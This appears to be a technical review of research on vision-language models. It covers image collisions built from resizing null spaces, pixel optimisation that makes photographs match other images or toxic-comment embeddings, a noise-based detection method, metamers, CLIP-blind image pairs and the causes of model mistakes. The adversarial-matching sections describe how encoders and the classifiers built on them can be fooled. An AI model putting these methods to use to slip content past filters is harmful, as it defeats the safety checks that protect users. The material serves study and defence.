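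None of the 147 control attempts produced a collision. Of these, 72 used rounded patterns, 45 used patterns outside the null space, and 30 used images that the program did not shrink. In 18 colliding pairs, 8 in Qwen2.5-VL and 10 in LLaVA-1.5, the model's internal scores for the two images were exactly the same, whereas the scores differed in all 18 matching controls. VisualPRM-8B returned invalid scores on every hardware setting the researchers tried, so the identical inputs are the only evidence for that model.

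### Which resizing programs allow the construction

Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that, because shrinking an image reduces the number of pixels, every sufficiently wide image has a whole-number pattern that vanishes when the image is shrunk. An 8-bit pixel can't change by more than 255, so the pattern is usable only if its entries are small enough. They calculate a lower bound on the largest entry from the resizing weights, without running the model. If the bound is above 255, the construction is impossible. Otherwise, a program searches for a usable pattern.

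The table gives the largest entry of the pattern they found for each resizing method. Box resizing is plain averaging, and bilinear and Lanczos resizing use other weights.

| Method | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 6 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | impossible | 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bilinear | impossible | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box | not determined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
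| Lanczos | impossible | impossible | impossible | not determined | 35 | 16 |

With Lanczos resizing at a ratio of 2, the construction would need an entry of at least 63,150. It is possible at larger ratios, so changing the resizing method does not remove the problem at every image size.

The researchers then examined 20 combinations, each pairing a published model's bicubic resizing with particular input and output sizes. The construction works for 17 of them, including settings for CLIP, SigLIP, BLIP-2 and Pixtral. All 17 shrink the image by a whole-number ratio of 2, 3, 4 or 6. For example, the construction works when a 448-pixel image is resized to CLIP's 224-pixel input. It does not work for Fuyu and Idefics2 at a ratio of 1.5 or for MiniCPM-V at 2.5. Four of the 20 combinations, including those for Fuyu and Idefics2, use sizes that the software does not use by default, so their results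 do not describe those models in normal use.

The construction works with some resizing methods even when the ratio is not a whole number. At a ratio of 3.01, it works with bilinear and box resizing but is impossible with bicubic resizing.

Collisions can still occur in an excluded setting. The exclusions cover only patterns that vanish exactly and therefore work on any background with enough room for the changes. At a ratio of 2.5, they cover only those that make the same changes in every affected row. Resizing programs round their results, so calculated values of 100.2 and 100.4 both become 100. Whether two images collide through rounding depends on the background, and the researchers did not search for such cases. They must exist, because shrinking a picture from 672 to 448 pixels on each side, a ratio of 1.5, keeps only four ninths as many values, which leaves fewer possible results than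 originals.

### How likely these collisions are in use

An attacker who can choose an image's size can often pick one that the model shrinks by a suitable ratio. Ordinary images rarely have such a size. Cakiroglu and colleagues checked 200 images from existing tests of vision-language models, and none had an original size that Qwen2.5-VL's software would shrink by a whole-number ratio.

They therefore resized all 200 to 896 by 896 pixels before adding marks. Marks can be added only where the pixels are neither too dark nor too bright, because the altered values must stay between 0 and 255. A band across the full width failed on every image. With shorter marks in suitable places, the method produced colliding pairs from 48 images, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. Enlarging the canvas with a border instead of resizing the picture produced 13 pairs, 5 of them with legible marks.

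Many images also reach the encoder without shrinking. Qwen2.5-VL resizes an image only if it exceeds a set number of pixels or its sides do not fit the patch grid, so the construction fails for smaller images that already fit. Saving the altered image as a JPEG changes its pixel values, so a pair that collided may no longer collide after compression.

These tests prove that exact collisions between visibly different images can occur in the preprocessing of widely used models. But the researchers constructed the images to collide, and they did not measure how many of a model's ordinary mistakes come from details lost in preprocessing.

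## Different images given matching embeddings by optimisation

Cakiroglu and colleagues built image pairs that become identical before they reach the encoder. Salman and colleagues looked for image pairs that become similar in the encoder itself. Their program altered the pixels of one image until its pooled embedding came close to that of a very different image. They based their claim about the lizard on these experiments.

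### Directions that change the vector and directions that don't

Suppose an encoder takes two pixel values, a and b, and returns the number ab/100. For the picture (100, 100), the output is 100. The Jacobian of an encoder at an image is a table of the rates at which each output number changes with each pixel value, with one row per output number and one column per pixel value. Here it has one row, (b/100, a/100), which equals (1, 1) at the picture (100, 100).

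Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change to the picture predicts the change in the output. If pixel a rises from 100 to 101 and pixel b falls from 100 to 99, the predicted change is 1 − 1 = 0, and the true output moves only from 100 to 99.99. The directions with a predicted change of zero form the null space. The directions perpendicular to them form the normal space, where the output can change quickly. For example, raising both pixels by 1 moves the output from 100 to 102.01.

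A null space describes only the effect of small changes to one image. Continuing in the same direction from (101, 99) to (150, 50) lowers the output to 75. The images with an output of 100 lie on a curve, which also passes through (200, 50). The Jacobian there is (0.5, 2), so the null direction has changed from (1, −1) to (4, −1).

ImageBind's Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. Its null space therefore has at least 149,504 dimensions, more than 99% of the input dimensions. This follows from the input and output sizes, so it would also be true of an untrained encoder.

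A singular value decomposition of the Jacobian finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the encoder scales a small step in that direction. At (100, 100), the two-pixel encoder has one non-zero singular value, √2, for the direction in which both pixels rise equally. ImageBind can have up to 1,024 non-zero singular values. For the photograph that Salman and colleagues analysed, a few were much larger than the rest. When the researchers moved the image along these directions, the vector changed at rates that agreed well with the singular values.

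They then measured the rate of change along 10,000 random directions inside the null space and found it consistently small. It was much larger along directions chosen at random from the whole space. The rate along the directions their matching program used was about 100 times the rate along those random directions and about 10,000 times the rate in the null space.

Geometry explains part of the gap between random and optimised directions, because a random direction lies mostly in the null space. If all 1,024 singular values were equal, a step orthogonal to the null space would change the vector about 12 times as much as a random step of the same length. If only one were non-zero, a step in the best direction would change it about 388 times as much as a typical random step. A factor of 100 is therefore consistent with a few dominant directions.

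### Matching one image to another

The matching program starts from an image x₀ and looks for a change Δx that makes the following loss small:

L = ½ ‖f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_t)‖²

Here f is the frozen encoder and x_t is the target image. The loss is zero only if the two images' embeddings are equal. The program repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This direction always lies in the normal space at the current image, which is why a tiny change to the pixels can move its embedding a long way.

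The result is an altered photograph that looks like x₀ but has a vector close to the target's. Its vector is very different from that of x₀ even though the two images look the same, which shows that the encoder is excessively sensitive. Only the altered photograph and the target are a near collision, because they look different but have similar vectors.

Salman and colleagues gave the altered photographs to ImageBind's unmodified zero-shot classifier. It labelled five altered photographs of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The researchers also altered photographs of a church, some golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry to match the embedding of a photograph of a boy holding a tench, a freshwater fish. The classifier gave all five the same label as that photograph. In another example, the optimisation started from random noise and still reached the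 target's embedding.

The paper includes similar examples for other versions of CLIP and other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin. The researchers say they picked many of their examples at random and did not select among the results. They report the same outcome for every image they used, but do not give the number of attempts or a failure rate.

*Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024) used Imagenette, a collection of 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. ImageBind's zero-shot classifier labelled 99.38% of them correctly. For each class, the researchers chose as the target the photograph whose vector was closest to the class average. They then altered every photograph to match the vector of each of the other nine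 classes' targets, producing 120,546 images.

The researchers report that every attempt to match a target image's embedding succeeded without visible changes, and that the classifier gave the altered images the target's class. In a random sample of 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, was 47 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 0.45% of the brightness range, or roughly one level on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file.

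The researchers conclude that ImageBind's "systematic" accuracy on Imagenette is 0%. This is not comparable with the 99.38% of ordinary photographs that the classifier labels correctly, because the 0% was measured on images that a program had deliberately moved towards the wrong class. The 0% result shows that misclassified images exist very close to every photograph in the collection, but not how often a camera would produce one.

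### Matching an image to a text

Because ImageBind places images and texts in the same space, the target can also be the vector of a text. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, replaced f(x_t) in the loss with the text encoder's output for a toxic comment. They used 992 comments of one to three tokens and longer ones from a public collection. In one test, they matched a photograph of a strawberry to each of 68 one-token comments in turn, and the classifier picked the intended comment every time.

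The success rate was 100% for comments of each length. A match counted as a success if ImageBind's classifier picked the target text, so the rate measures the classifier's decisions, not how close the vectors were. A photograph with a similarity of 0.35 to the target comment and 0.25 to all the others would count as a success, although its vector would be far from the comment's. The 100% figure is good evidence that someone can make this classifier match a photograph to an arbitrary text, but weak evidence that an image and a text can have nearly the same embedding.

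### How much the matches prove

The matches are approximate. In a typical run on Imagenette, the altered photograph and the target reached a cosine similarity of 0.98, so their embeddings, scaled to length 1, were 0.2 apart. By the margin bound for zero-shot classifiers, if two class labels have a similarity of 0.8, the gap between their scores could differ by up to about 13 between the two images, which is more than enough to reverse a confident decision.

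The classifier usually gave the target's class a probability above 99.9%, so the remaining difference did not matter for these ten labels. It could matter more for finer distinctions, where margins tend to be smaller. On a collection with 20 classes, half of them dog breeds, ImageBind labelled only 75.37% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

Salman and colleagues expected some readers to dismiss their images as adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a particular classifier fail. They reply that their method is "classifier agnostic", since the loss contains the encoder but no classifier head. They conclude that any application built on these embeddings will not distinguish between images whose embeddings match.

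The reply is right about the method: someone with a copy of a public encoder can produce such an image without knowing anything about the products that use the encoder, and can then try the image on all of them. But the conclusion about every application holds only if the vectors are equal, and these were only close. The papers check the decisions mainly with ImageBind's own zero-shot classifier. They do not establish how a head trained on labelled examples, or a program that reads the patch vectors, would respond.

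They also do not report what happens when the altered pixel values are rounded to whole numbers, which is necessary to save an ordinary image file. This matters because the typical alteration is only about one brightness level, and rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels.

An experiment with random noise suggests that the classifier's decisions would often stay the same after rounding. Salman and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to altered photographs of parachutes, and the classifier still gave all of them the target's class. This noise is about five brightness levels if it was added to pixel values between 0 and 1, and more than one level if it was added to the rescaled values that the encoder receives. Either way, it is larger than the rounding error. The experiment doesn't cover JPEG compression, which changes pixels less randomly,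 and it measured decisions rather than distances between vectors.

With slightly more noise, at a standard deviation of 0.03, the classifier labelled most of the altered photographs as parachutes again. Original photographs were far more stable. The researchers made 100 noisy copies of one photograph from each class, and the classifier labelled every copy correctly up to a standard deviation of 0.3.

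This reversal shows that the linear approximation works only in a small region. Suppose the classifier scores "tench" higher than "parachute" by s on an altered photograph. If the encoder were linear nearby, noise would give this gap a normal distribution centred on s, so the gap would fall below zero for fewer than half of the noisy copies, however strong the noise was. Most copies changed back to "parachute", so the encoder can't be close to linear over that distance. The altered photographs seem to lie in small pockets where the vector matches the target's, surrounded by images that the classifier labels correctly.

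The same fragility makes the alterations detectable. The researchers added noise to an image and flagged the image as modified if the classifier's label changed:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct detections |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 64% |
| 0.04 to 0.3 (three values tested) | 100% |
| 0.7 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

The noise must be strong enough to change the labels of the altered images but weak enough to leave those of the original images unchanged. The method works even if an altered photograph and its target have almost the same vector, because it adds noise to the pixels and encodes the image again. The researchers did not test images optimised to withstand the noise, so the method may be less reliable against an attacker who expects it.

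The experiments also provide less support for Salman and colleagues' claims about null spaces. The researchers describe large connected regions in which the image changes substantially while the representation stays nearly constant, and they illustrate the idea with one path between images. But their matching program reaches the target's vector by moving through the normal space, so it proves that different-looking images can have similar vectors but doesn't show that a path of constant representation connects them. The 10,000 null-space measurements cover small steps from an image, and the null space may be quite different by the end of a long path.

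Most of the matched images are also slightly altered photographs. A million unaltered photographs might not include a lizard and a racing car with vectors this close together.

### Other searches for inputs that a network treats alike

Researchers have also used equivalent inputs to find out what a network has learned to ignore. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compares networks with human perception. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) follows paths along which a classifier's answer stays the same. *Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a classifier's last layer discards. These methods match inputs at different stages of the network, so their results support different conclusions.

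| Work | What the method changes | What it keeps the same | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | pixels | pooled embedding | similarity of 0.98 in a typical run |
| Feather and colleagues | pixels or sound wave | all activations at a chosen stage | correlation usually close to 1 |
| Benfenati and colleagues | patch or token vectors | class probabilities | equal apart from numerical error |
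| Yadid and colleagues | vector that the head receives | class scores | equal apart from numerical error |

#### Images and sounds that match at one stage

In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather and colleagues made model metamers by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the activations it produced at one stage of a network nearly matched those produced by a natural image or sound.

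The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's much more closely, by three different measures, than the activations of randomly chosen pairs of natural examples matched each other. The network also had to give the metamer and the original the same label. If a network had no classifier, the researchers trained a linear one to assign the labels.

People then sorted the natural images and the metamers into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. Two groups, of 22 and 21 people, each judged images from five vision networks. They recognised metamers from early stages fairly well, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. The networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the natural images. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

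In a similar test of two speech-recognition networks, twenty people heard two-second clips and had to identify the word in the middle of each from 793 possibilities. People were again much worse than the networks at recognising metamers from late stages.

Metamers made with other optimisation methods looked somewhat different, but people still couldn't recognise them. How closely a metamer's embedding matched the original's did not predict whether people recognised it. People also couldn't recognise metamers from networks trained without labels. Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images or sounds.

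The metamers in these experiments start as noise, so they avoid the objection that a matched photograph is a slightly altered picture of something else. The experiments also tested how other people saw the images, instead of relying on the researchers' own judgement of what looks different. But these people usually saw no object in the metamers, so the pairs consist of a natural image and something like static. They don't show that an encoder confuses two kinds of object that people can recognise.

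Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances beyond those its task requires. A product that uses a second, different encoder would therefore often be able to tell such a pair apart, although the experiment did not test this directly.

#### Paths along which the answer stays the same

Benfenati and colleagues start from an image's patch vectors or a text's token vectors, before they enter the transformer blocks. Their method calculates the Jacobian from these vectors to the final class probabilities, takes a small step in a random null direction, and recalculates the Jacobian before the next step. In the two-pixel example, these steps would follow the curve from (100, 100) to (200, 50) instead of leaving it in a straight line.

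They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, inputs connected by a path of constant output form a smooth surface. Each of these surfaces is one equivalence class, so a class may not include every input with the same output. For example, suppose a network returns (a − b)² for two pixels a and b. The pictures (110, 100) and (100, 110) both give 100, but they are in separate classes because any path between them must pass through a picture where a = b and the output is 0.

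The researchers tested two vision transformers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also tested BERT language encoders on two collections of text. For comparison, they ran a second version of the method that followed the directions that change the output. They counted how often two classes swapped places in the ranking by probability. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two step sizes, this happened on average 0.12 times per 1,000 steps with the version designed to keep the output constant, and 18.7 times with the version designed to change it.

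The method converts the new vectors back into pixels or words to show what they mean. In a published example, a picture of a cat still looked like a cat after 750 steps of either version, but the classifier labelled the image from the second version a dog. For the paths of constant output, the classifier gave the decoded inputs almost the same probabilities as the vectors.

Matching class probabilities is a weaker condition than matching representations. The experiments also search near particular inputs and don't turn an image of a cat into one of a racing car. Longer searches in large models would be slow, since the time each step takes grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

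#### What a classifier's last layer ignores

Yadid and colleagues examine the null space of the head rather than the encoder. A linear head that computes the score z₁ + z₂ gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (2, 2). These vectors differ by (1, −1), which lies in the head's null space, and removing that component from (3, 1) gives (2, 2). Because the head is linear, moving any distance in a null direction doesn't change the score, which is not true of an encoder. ResNet-50's head turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

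To interpret what the head discards, the researchers trained a linear map from each network's vectors to CLIP's image space. They then removed the null component from a vector and computed two scores in that space. The image score is the angle between the vector before and after removal. The attribute score is the change in the vector's angle to the embedding of a text such as "an image of a jellyfish". Ideally, the attribute score for the correct class is small, because the null component should contain details such as the background, not information about the class.

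The researchers compared five networks on 10,000 vectors each, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DinoViT, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels before its classifier was trained, had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score. Its attribute scores were typically below 1°. ResNet-50's attribute scores were larger and varied between classes, and were especially high for porcupines and sports cars. The networks ranked in the same order when they replaced CLIP with another model.

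The researchers also deliberately moved vectors of sports cars within the null space towards "an image of a jellyfish" until the image score was 40°. The attribute score for "jellyfish" reached 5.0° for DinoViT and between 9.2° and 12.4° for the other four networks, while the class scores stayed the same. On the researchers' scale, attribute scores below about 3° correspond to barely visible changes and larger ones to clear differences in meaning.

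The linear map to CLIP adds uncertainty to these angles. In a test on 2,000 images, its output had an average similarity of 0.895 with the true CLIP vectors, or an angle of about 27°. More complex maps were only slightly better. An error this large doesn't necessarily affect comparisons between two vectors that pass through the same map, but it makes the absolute angles hard to interpret.

These pairs match only in their class scores, so they are not collisions in the encoder. Yadid and colleagues also generated pictures from the altered vectors, but only as illustrations. Nobody has shown that the network would produce the altered vector from such a picture or from any real photograph.

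## Ordinary images that vision-language models confuse

Ordinary, unaltered photographs can also have nearly identical vectors. *Eyes Wide Shut?* collected 150 pairs of such photographs and tested whether vision-language models confuse them.

### How the researchers chose the pairs

The researchers searched two large collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for pairs of images that look different but to which CLIP gives similar representations. They measured how different the images look with DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. They called a pair "CLIP-blind" if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2.

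The MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) test has 300 questions, each about a visible difference between two paired images, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that always gives both images the same answer scores zero.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average, so they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. Of the models tested between September and December 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than random guessing, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. Newer models have replaced all of these systems, so the scores are now of historical interest. They also don't estimate how often the models erred on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose pairs that were likely to be difficult.

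### Which details cause trouble

The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine kinds. They then collected 15 image pairs of each kind for a second test, which measured whether several CLIP-type models could match the two images in each pair with the right descriptions. The table compares OpenAI's CLIP with two larger successors, DFN and EVA02.

| Kind of detail | CLIP (0.4 billion parameters) | DFN (1 billion) | EVA02 (5 billion) |
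|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Presence of a feature | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Quantity | 20.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Position and relations | 13.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Physical structure | 20.0% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Text | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |

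The researchers conclude that larger networks and more data help only with colour and state. Small differences in score mean little because each pair is worth 6.7 points, but DFN also did better than CLIP on viewpoint, solving eight pairs rather than two. Orientation and text remained difficult for every model they tested.

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models that use CLIP's encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7 for both. This is weak evidence that the encoder caused their mistakes, because some details may be hard for any model. Also, with only nine kinds of detail, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.07 and 0.93.

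### Adding a second encoder

The researchers then retrained LLaVA with DINOv2 vectors as well as CLIP's. In one version they added the two encoders' patch vectors in various proportions. In another they interleaved them, so the language model received both sets.

| Vectors that LLaVA received | MMVP pairs correct | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| Sum, half DINOv2 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
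| Sum, three quarters DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |

Interleaving roughly tripled the number of pairs the model answered correctly, and did not make it worse at following instructions. The gain was much smaller with the newer LLaVA-1.5, whose score rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150.

The researchers had kept only pairs of photographs to which DINOv2 gives clearly different vectors, so a model with DINOv2 as its only encoder had an advantage on this test. It still did worse than random guessing and failed on most pairs, so nearly equal vectors can't be the only cause of the mistakes.

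### Pooled embedding or patch vectors

The researchers chose the pairs by their pooled embeddings, but LLaVA reads the patch vectors. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested how much this matters. They turned MMVP into a task of matching images with captions and gave it to several models with the same frozen CLIP encoder. CLIP matched 14.0% of the pairs correctly, LLaVA-1.5-7B 36.0% and LLaMA-3-V-8B 50.0%. LLaVA therefore succeeded where CLIP failed on at least 22% of all the pairs, though some of these successes may have been lucky guesses.

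A version of LLaVA-1.5 was trained with a language model that received only the class token's vector from each image. On the What'sUp photographs of objects to the left or right of each other, its pair accuracy was 8.7% and 4.9% in the collection's two parts, compared with 68.9% and 78.4% for the corresponding version with patch vectors. Both versions used the same language model, so its ability to reason could not make up for the missing patch vectors.

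However, patch vectors alone did not make CLIP accurate. In the first part of the collection, its pair accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.7% when the researchers trained it to use them, and to 22.3% when they also marked each patch's position, but both scores are still below chance. Replacing the text encoder with a stronger one lowered the score to 10.7%, and training CLIP on LLaVA's data without these changes left its accuracy at 1.9%.

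Similar pooled embeddings are a plausible cause of a zero-shot classifier's mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about how a model that takes patch vectors as input behaves.

### Three explanations for a wrong answer

One photograph taken by a blind person came with the question "What is the fifth number?" The correct answer was 8, but LLaVA answered 18. There are at least three possible explanations. Preprocessing or the encoder may have discarded the detail needed to answer. The connector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into input for the language model, may have lost it. Or the language model may have received the detail and failed to use it.

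To tell these explanations apart, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the digit from the vectors at each stage. If a probe succeeds before the connector but not after it, the connector probably lost the digit. If a probe succeeds after the connector and the model still answers wrongly, the digit was available but the model didn't use it.

A probe's success is better evidence than its failure, because a probe, like any other head, may miss information that is present. *Certified Interface Aliases* notes that a successful probe can also mislead if it has fitted arbitrary labels, which researchers can check by training it on a control task. Only an exact match between representations, as in the certified pairs, would prove that the distinction is absent, and natural photographs rarely produce one.

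Another method is to block a route inside the language model and see whether the answer changes. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes two routes from the image to the answer, one direct and one through the question tokens, which take up visual information. The second route can sometimes serve as a fallback, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean that the model didn't use the image.

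### Loss between encoder and language model

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined the connectors of three models in *Lost in Embeddings*. They compared each image's nearest neighbours in a collection before and after the connector. They then used photographs of 200 bird species to test how often the five nearest neighbours included a bird of the same species.

| Model | Numbers per image, before and after | Neighbours kept | Same species among nearest five, before and after |
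|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 589,824 and 2,359,296 | 40% | 21.8% and 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 663,552 and 262,144 | 39% | 30.8% and 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 737,280 and 516,096 | 8% | 11.7% and 26.4% |

(The paper's text gives a relative fall of 41.4% for LLaVA, but the figures in its table imply about 21%.)

A connector can change which representations are nearest neighbours without losing information. For example, the point B = (1, 0) is nearer to A = (0, 0) than C = (0, 2) is. If a connector multiplies the first coordinate by 3, B moves to (3, 0) and C becomes the nearer one, although dividing by 3 would restore the original points. Qwen2.5-VL's connector kept the fewest neighbours, yet it made the search for birds of the same species much more successful.

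Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL compress the vectors (second column), so by the dimension argument their connectors must map some different possible inputs to the same output. LLaVA's connector returns four times as many numbers as it receives, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

To measure this more directly, the researchers trained a second network for each model to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. They compared the reconstruction error with the quality of the model's image captions, measured by CIDEr, a score for agreement with human-written captions. On the COCO collection of everyday photographs, LLaVA scored 87.0 on the quarter of images with the lowest error and 74.0 on the quarter with the highest. For Idefics2, the scores were 66.1 and 40.8. For Qwen2.5-VL, error and caption quality were unrelated.

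The collection of questions from blind people provides more specific evidence because it marks which part of each photograph contains the answer. LLaVA tended to answer wrongly when the error was high in that part, but not when it was high elsewhere. In the example with the fifth number, patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. Idefics2 tended to answer wrongly when the error was high in either place, and Qwen2.5-VL again showed no clear relationship between the error and wrong answers.

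These are correlations, and a small or blurred digit may be hard both to reconstruct and to read. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the connector lost the information or the reconstruction network failed to learn how to recover it. With the same LLaVA connector, they measured an error of 0.050 with a simple network and 0.237 with a transformer on the photographs by blind people. They used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the higher errors for these models (0.80 and 1.07 on COCO, against 0.09 for LLaVA) may partly reflect the choice of network.

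### What a language model can restore

An image patch showing only fur may belong to a cat's ear or its tail. Some stage of the system has to combine the patch with its surroundings to identify the part. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) investigates whether the language model can do this if the encoder doesn't.

They used 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animals, with 2,840 marked body parts. At each layer of the language model, they converted the vectors of a part's patches into a ranking of words and recorded the rank r of the correct word, such as "ear". With a vocabulary of V words, the score is

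1 − log r / log V.

If V is 32,000, a correct word in eighth place scores about 0.80. The three main models averaged about 0.80 or more, which means the right word was usually near the top, not that it came first 80% of the time.

The researchers then stopped the patches of a body part from receiving information from the rest of the image. When they did this in the language model alone, the score fell only slightly, so the encoder's vectors already identified most parts. When they did it in both the encoder and the language model, the score collapsed. When they did it in the encoder alone, LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered most of the lost score, and models with smaller language models recovered less.

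This recovery is consistent with the theorem that further reasoning can't separate inputs with the same representation. The ear's vector no longer contained information about its surroundings, but the vectors of the other patches still described the rest of the cat, and the language model could combine the vectors.

Blocking the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.5-13B, but blocking the last 18 did about as much damage as blocking all 24. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers extract visual features that the language model can't supply. But keeping only the first six intact brought almost no benefit, so their comparison seems to point to layers 7 to 18 instead.

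### Details that a model has but doesn't use

*Seeing Is Not Addressing* (Jeon, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that image vectors contain information the system doesn't use. The researchers made 23,040 images that combine different shapes, hues and patterns, then tested how well frozen image vectors separate these properties and how well a text search finds them. Some distinctions were easy to detect in the image vectors but hard to find by text search. Adding directions derived from example images narrowed the gap. The image encoder had therefore preserved these distinctions, but the text side failed to pick them out.

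Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues reported in 2024 that vision-language models also struggled to tell whether two circles overlap. *Certified Interface Aliases* cites their work as a case where a model represents a visual fact but doesn't use it. If this is right, the remedy is to change how the later stages read the encoder's vectors rather than to replace the encoder, since the vectors already contain the information needed.

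Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, propose that such information goes unused because similarities between images differ from similarities between texts, which makes it hard to translate between their representations. Two street scenes in COCO had an image similarity of 0.96 but a caption similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had an image similarity of −0.06 but a caption similarity of 0.97.

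The researchers also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", using words and averaged photographs of the same things. Text encoders ranked the right answer in the top ten more than 75% of the time, and image encoders less than 45%. They report that a vision-language model can fail to recognise a concept that both its image encoder and its language model have learned, if the concept was missing from the paired training data. Models failed less often when these two parts were better aligned. However, the proofs concern linear maps, and LLaVA's connector is not linear.

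### Sorting mistakes by cause

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, developed a series of tests for questions that require both recognition and knowledge, such as the native region of an insect in a photograph. They used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals, after removing every question that any of their four models could answer from a blank white image.

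Their first test checks recognition by requiring the model to answer yes to the correct name and no to three other names of the same type. Random answers would pass one time in 16. If the model recognises the insect but answers the original question wrongly, the researchers name the insect in the question and ask again. A correct answer now means that the model had learned the fact but failed to retrieve it from the image. If the answer is still wrong, they classify the fact as unknown.

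To produce failures caused by poor images, the researchers started with photographs that the model recognised and added blur, noise and compression until it no longer recognised them. They chose how many of these failures to produce, so the number can't be used to estimate how often poor images cause mistakes in practice.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model began its answer. Vectors from the image part of the input were most useful for predicting recognition, and vectors from the end of the prompt were most useful for predicting a correct answer. Both only weakly predicted whether the model had failed to retrieve a fact or never knew it. Choosing a remedy based on the predicted failure, such as repairing the image or supplying facts, raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. Some remedies add information, so this gain doesn't measure how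 much the model could have extracted from the original image.

Any of the three explanations could still account for a failure to recognise the insect. Its markings may be missing from the vectors, the connector may have lost them, or the language model may not associate them with the right name. Vo and colleagues therefore describe their categories as practical diagnoses, not proof of the cause.

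Other attempts to assign causes have a similar weakness. *Certified Interface Aliases* cites an audit that attributed 86.9% of a strong model's errors in visual mathematics to perception. The audit used another model as the judge, and that model could not check what visual information had reached the first one. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested whether they could use a score computed from the preprocessed image to choose the best response to a possible mistake: accept the answer, look again, reason further or encode the image at higher resolution. The best response varied across ordinary test questions, but none of the scores they tried led to better results than always accepting the answer.

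### Twenty thousand similar screenshots

High similarity among the embeddings of a whole collection can also look like lost information. In *UISearch*, Ayli, Jalloul and colleagues (2025) computed embeddings for about 20,000 screenshots of one company's financial software. The average cosine similarity between two screenshots was 0.94 (standard deviation 0.041) with a basic version of CLIP and 0.89 with DINOv2. They call this "representation collapse" and say it makes search rankings nearly random.

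The average similarity of 0.94 doesn't support this conclusion by itself. Some of the similarity may come from the crowding of embeddings, and screens from one company's software do look alike. For a large collection of vectors of length 1, the average similarity is almost exactly the squared length of their average vector, so 0.94 measures how much the screenshots' vectors have in common. Subtracting the average vector from all of them loses no information and reduces the average dot product to about zero.

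Similarities of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 can reflect real differences between screenshots, although Ayli and colleagues also argue that they differ only by measurement noise. An encoder without random steps gives a screenshot the same vector each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, and a search uses only the order of the similarities. In the artificial encoder described earlier, a common part makes up 90% of every vector's squared length. If the distinctive parts of three screenshots have similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with the distinctive part of a query, the full similarities are 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, which keeps the screenshots in the same order.

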